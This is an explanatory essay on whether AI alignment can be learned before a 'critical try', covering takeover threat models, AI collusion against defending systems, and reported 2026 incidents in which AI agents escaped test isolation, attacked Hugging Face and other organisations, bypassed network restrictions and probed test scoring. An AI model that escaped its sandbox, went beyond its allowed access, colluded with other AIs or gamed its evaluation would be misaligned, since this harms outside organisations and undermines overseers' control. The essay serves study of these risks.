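An invented example shows why the amount developers learn from earlier experiments matters. Suppose an AI could have ten separate faults, any one of which would be fatal on the critical try. Without those experiments, developers have an even chance of avoiding each fault, so their chance of avoiding all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If work on weaker systems raises each chance to 90%, the overall chance becomes 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Success is then more than 300 times as likely, but the attempt will still probably fail. With only two possible faults, the same experiments would give an 81% chance of success.

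Researchers can therefore learn a great deal from experiments, as Christiano argues, and still not learn enough, as Yudkowsky argues. The outcome depends on how many independent ways there are to fail and how reliably each lesson carries over to the stronger system.

### Whether a critical try has to happen

Carlsmith doubts that every form of critical try is inevitable. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* ties the critical try to the moment when AI first gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried. From then on, limits on the AI's abilities no longer protect people, so their safety depends on what it chooses to do.

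Carlsmith thinks people may be able to stop any single AI from reaching that point by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. The rest of the world would probably depend on other AIs to do this. For instance, defending against a superhuman hacker might take a superhuman security system. If the defending AIs could coordinate with the one they were guarding against, together they would have the advantage that none had alone. Preventing them from communicating secretly might help, but Carlsmith expects that to be difficult once AIs operate in ways people can't follow.

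Many AIs could also disempower people without agreeing to do so. A war or a natural disaster, for example, might give several of them a reason to seize power at about the same time. If the attempts came months apart, people would have a better chance of dealing with each one before the next.

This analysis makes the critical try harder to recognise. It might be the launch of one very powerful model, or the gradual handover of an economy to thousands of moderately powerful ones, in which case no particular day would look like a test.

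*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test". In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book for *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier argued that people will have more than one shot if AI improves continuously. *Contra Collier on IABIED* replied by comparing the problem to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers discover late. Experience with spacecraft would help, but if there is time for only one mission, people still have one shot. It argued that people may likewise learn something from an AI's failed takeover attempt, but not how to handle an AI strong enough to succeed.

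Clara Collier replied that this simply assumes a misaligned superintelligence would be strong enough to defeat humanity. Taking over the world might require new biology, for example, and the biologists she had spoken to doubted that anyone could develop it without many slow experiments. She expects AI to pass through a wide range of ability levels at which it outperforms human experts but still can't defeat humanity, and she thinks a lot depends on what people do while it is in that range.

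The reply to Collier is right about the definition. Gradual progress gives people more practice, but there is still a first time they face an AI that could win. Gradual progress does affect the odds, though, because a long period of strong but beatable AI would let people practise under conditions much closer to the critical ones. Collier also notes that she has less to prove than her opponents, since she claims only that gradual progress might save us, whereas the book claims that no current plan can work.

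### Crossing the gap in small steps

One proposal is to avoid a large jump in capability. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) suggests that developers first train AI agents to do research tasks that take a human expert about 12 months, which people can still check. Developers would then ask those agents to build a system that people can trust with 24-month tasks, and so on. Each generation would have to align only a slightly more capable successor, and the labor available for checking would grow along with the amount of work to check.

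A critic in the essay's comments replies that this assumes the hardest part is already solved, because developers can train the first generation well only if they can already tell good alignment research from bad. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it were holding a ball, and the human raters couldn't tell the difference. The critic fears that AI will similarly learn to produce alignment plans that only look good. The essay's author answers that the first agents need to behave well only on tasks much like those they trained on, which is less demanding than behaving well with unlimited power.

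Errors can also accumulate over small steps. If each generation has a 99% chance of producing a trustworthy successor, the chance that 20 generations in a row will do so is 82%. At 95% per generation, it falls to 36%. The essay expresses the hope that a trustworthy generation could find and repair mistakes it inherited, which would improve these odds. An untrustworthy generation that hid inherited mistakes would make the odds worse.

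Even gradual progress includes a step that people can't rehearse. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith calls the central problem "generalization without room for mistakes". An AI must reject every catastrophically dangerous option it is offered, but nobody can safely offer it a real one as a test. In another essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he divides the task in two. Developers have to prevent an AI from faking good behaviour while they watch. They also have to understand how an AI that isn't faking will behave in new situations, and be right the first time safety depends on it.

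Carlsmith uses the Moon landing as a comparison, which NASA had rehearsed at lower stakes. His work suggests that he and Yudkowsky mostly disagree about whether AI developers can find practice conditions similar enough to the real situation.

### Evidence on transfer, and what each side predicts

Current models provide some evidence on both sides. The book reports that in 2022 companies trained chatbots in English to refuse certain dangerous requests, and that in 2024 users could still get round the refusals by asking in Portuguese. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* cites research in which models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also followed them in programming and in other languages. Willingness to follow instructions therefore carried over to new settings better than a specific prohibition did.

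Collier gives a longer-term example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious for hostile outbursts. By 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and such behaviour was very rare. Developers had corrected a visible fault, and it stayed corrected as models improved. But Collier does not expect the same techniques to be enough for much more capable and independent systems. None of these examples involves an AI that had anything to gain from deceiving its developers.

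| Question | Yudkowsky and Soares | Critics who expect more transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Will weaker systems show warning signs? | Yes, but some of the worst problems will appear only in dangerous systems | Yes, often because AIs will try to deceive people before they are good at it |
| Will fixes keep working? | Many will fail as systems become more capable | Many will carry over if the steps are small and people have time |
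| What happens at the critical try? | Near-certain catastrophe with present methods | Anything from a modest to a high risk |

Both sides expect weaker AIs to misbehave, so another example of misbehaviour does little to settle the dispute. A more informative test is whether developers notice a failure promptly, explain it correctly and prevent it in the next model.

### The incidents of 2026

The most serious known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them had joined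 the attack.

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, a week after it had ended, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI's discovery still came soon enough because the harm was recoverable, but the same delay would have ruled out any correction if the system had been able to do irreversible damage.

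OpenAI's competitor Anthropic also discovered breaches late. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Access to an Australian Medicare portal also became known only after a delay.

OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood all published reports explaining the Hugging Face attack on 26 August. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. If so, the incident fits Wentworth's concern about measurement better than the idea of an AI seeking power for its own sake. The agents treated the score as something to investigate by any available means, including attacking an outside company. But they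 were taking a hacking test, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to what the same models would do in ordinary work.

Both companies changed their plans. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted hacking tests involving outside systems and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

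These measures did not prevent a similar failure. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got round a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that training run and, within days, paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

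The September agent did far less harm than the July ones, and OpenAI responded within days. But in both cases an agent crossed a boundary that its developers had believed was secure. This suggests OpenAI had been more successful at closing the route used in July than at curbing its agents' tendency to look for such routes. Nobody outside the company knows how many other attempts the new safeguards blocked, so the recurrence doesn't show that the safeguards were useless.

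A test by the UK's AI Security Institute allows a rough comparison between two generations of OpenAI's models. It recorded how often each model, in a simulated environment, completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment. GPT-6 Astra, tested before release with some of its safeguards switched off, did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). This looks like a problem that grows with capability, as Yudkowsky would predict. However, the test counted completed attacks, so Astra may have been better at finishing them without being more inclined to start. The weaker model also showed the problem, as his critics would predict.

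Late in September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The company found the fault before release and accepted a commercial cost to avoid the risk. But internal testing will keep working only as long as OpenAI's models misbehave where the company can see it.
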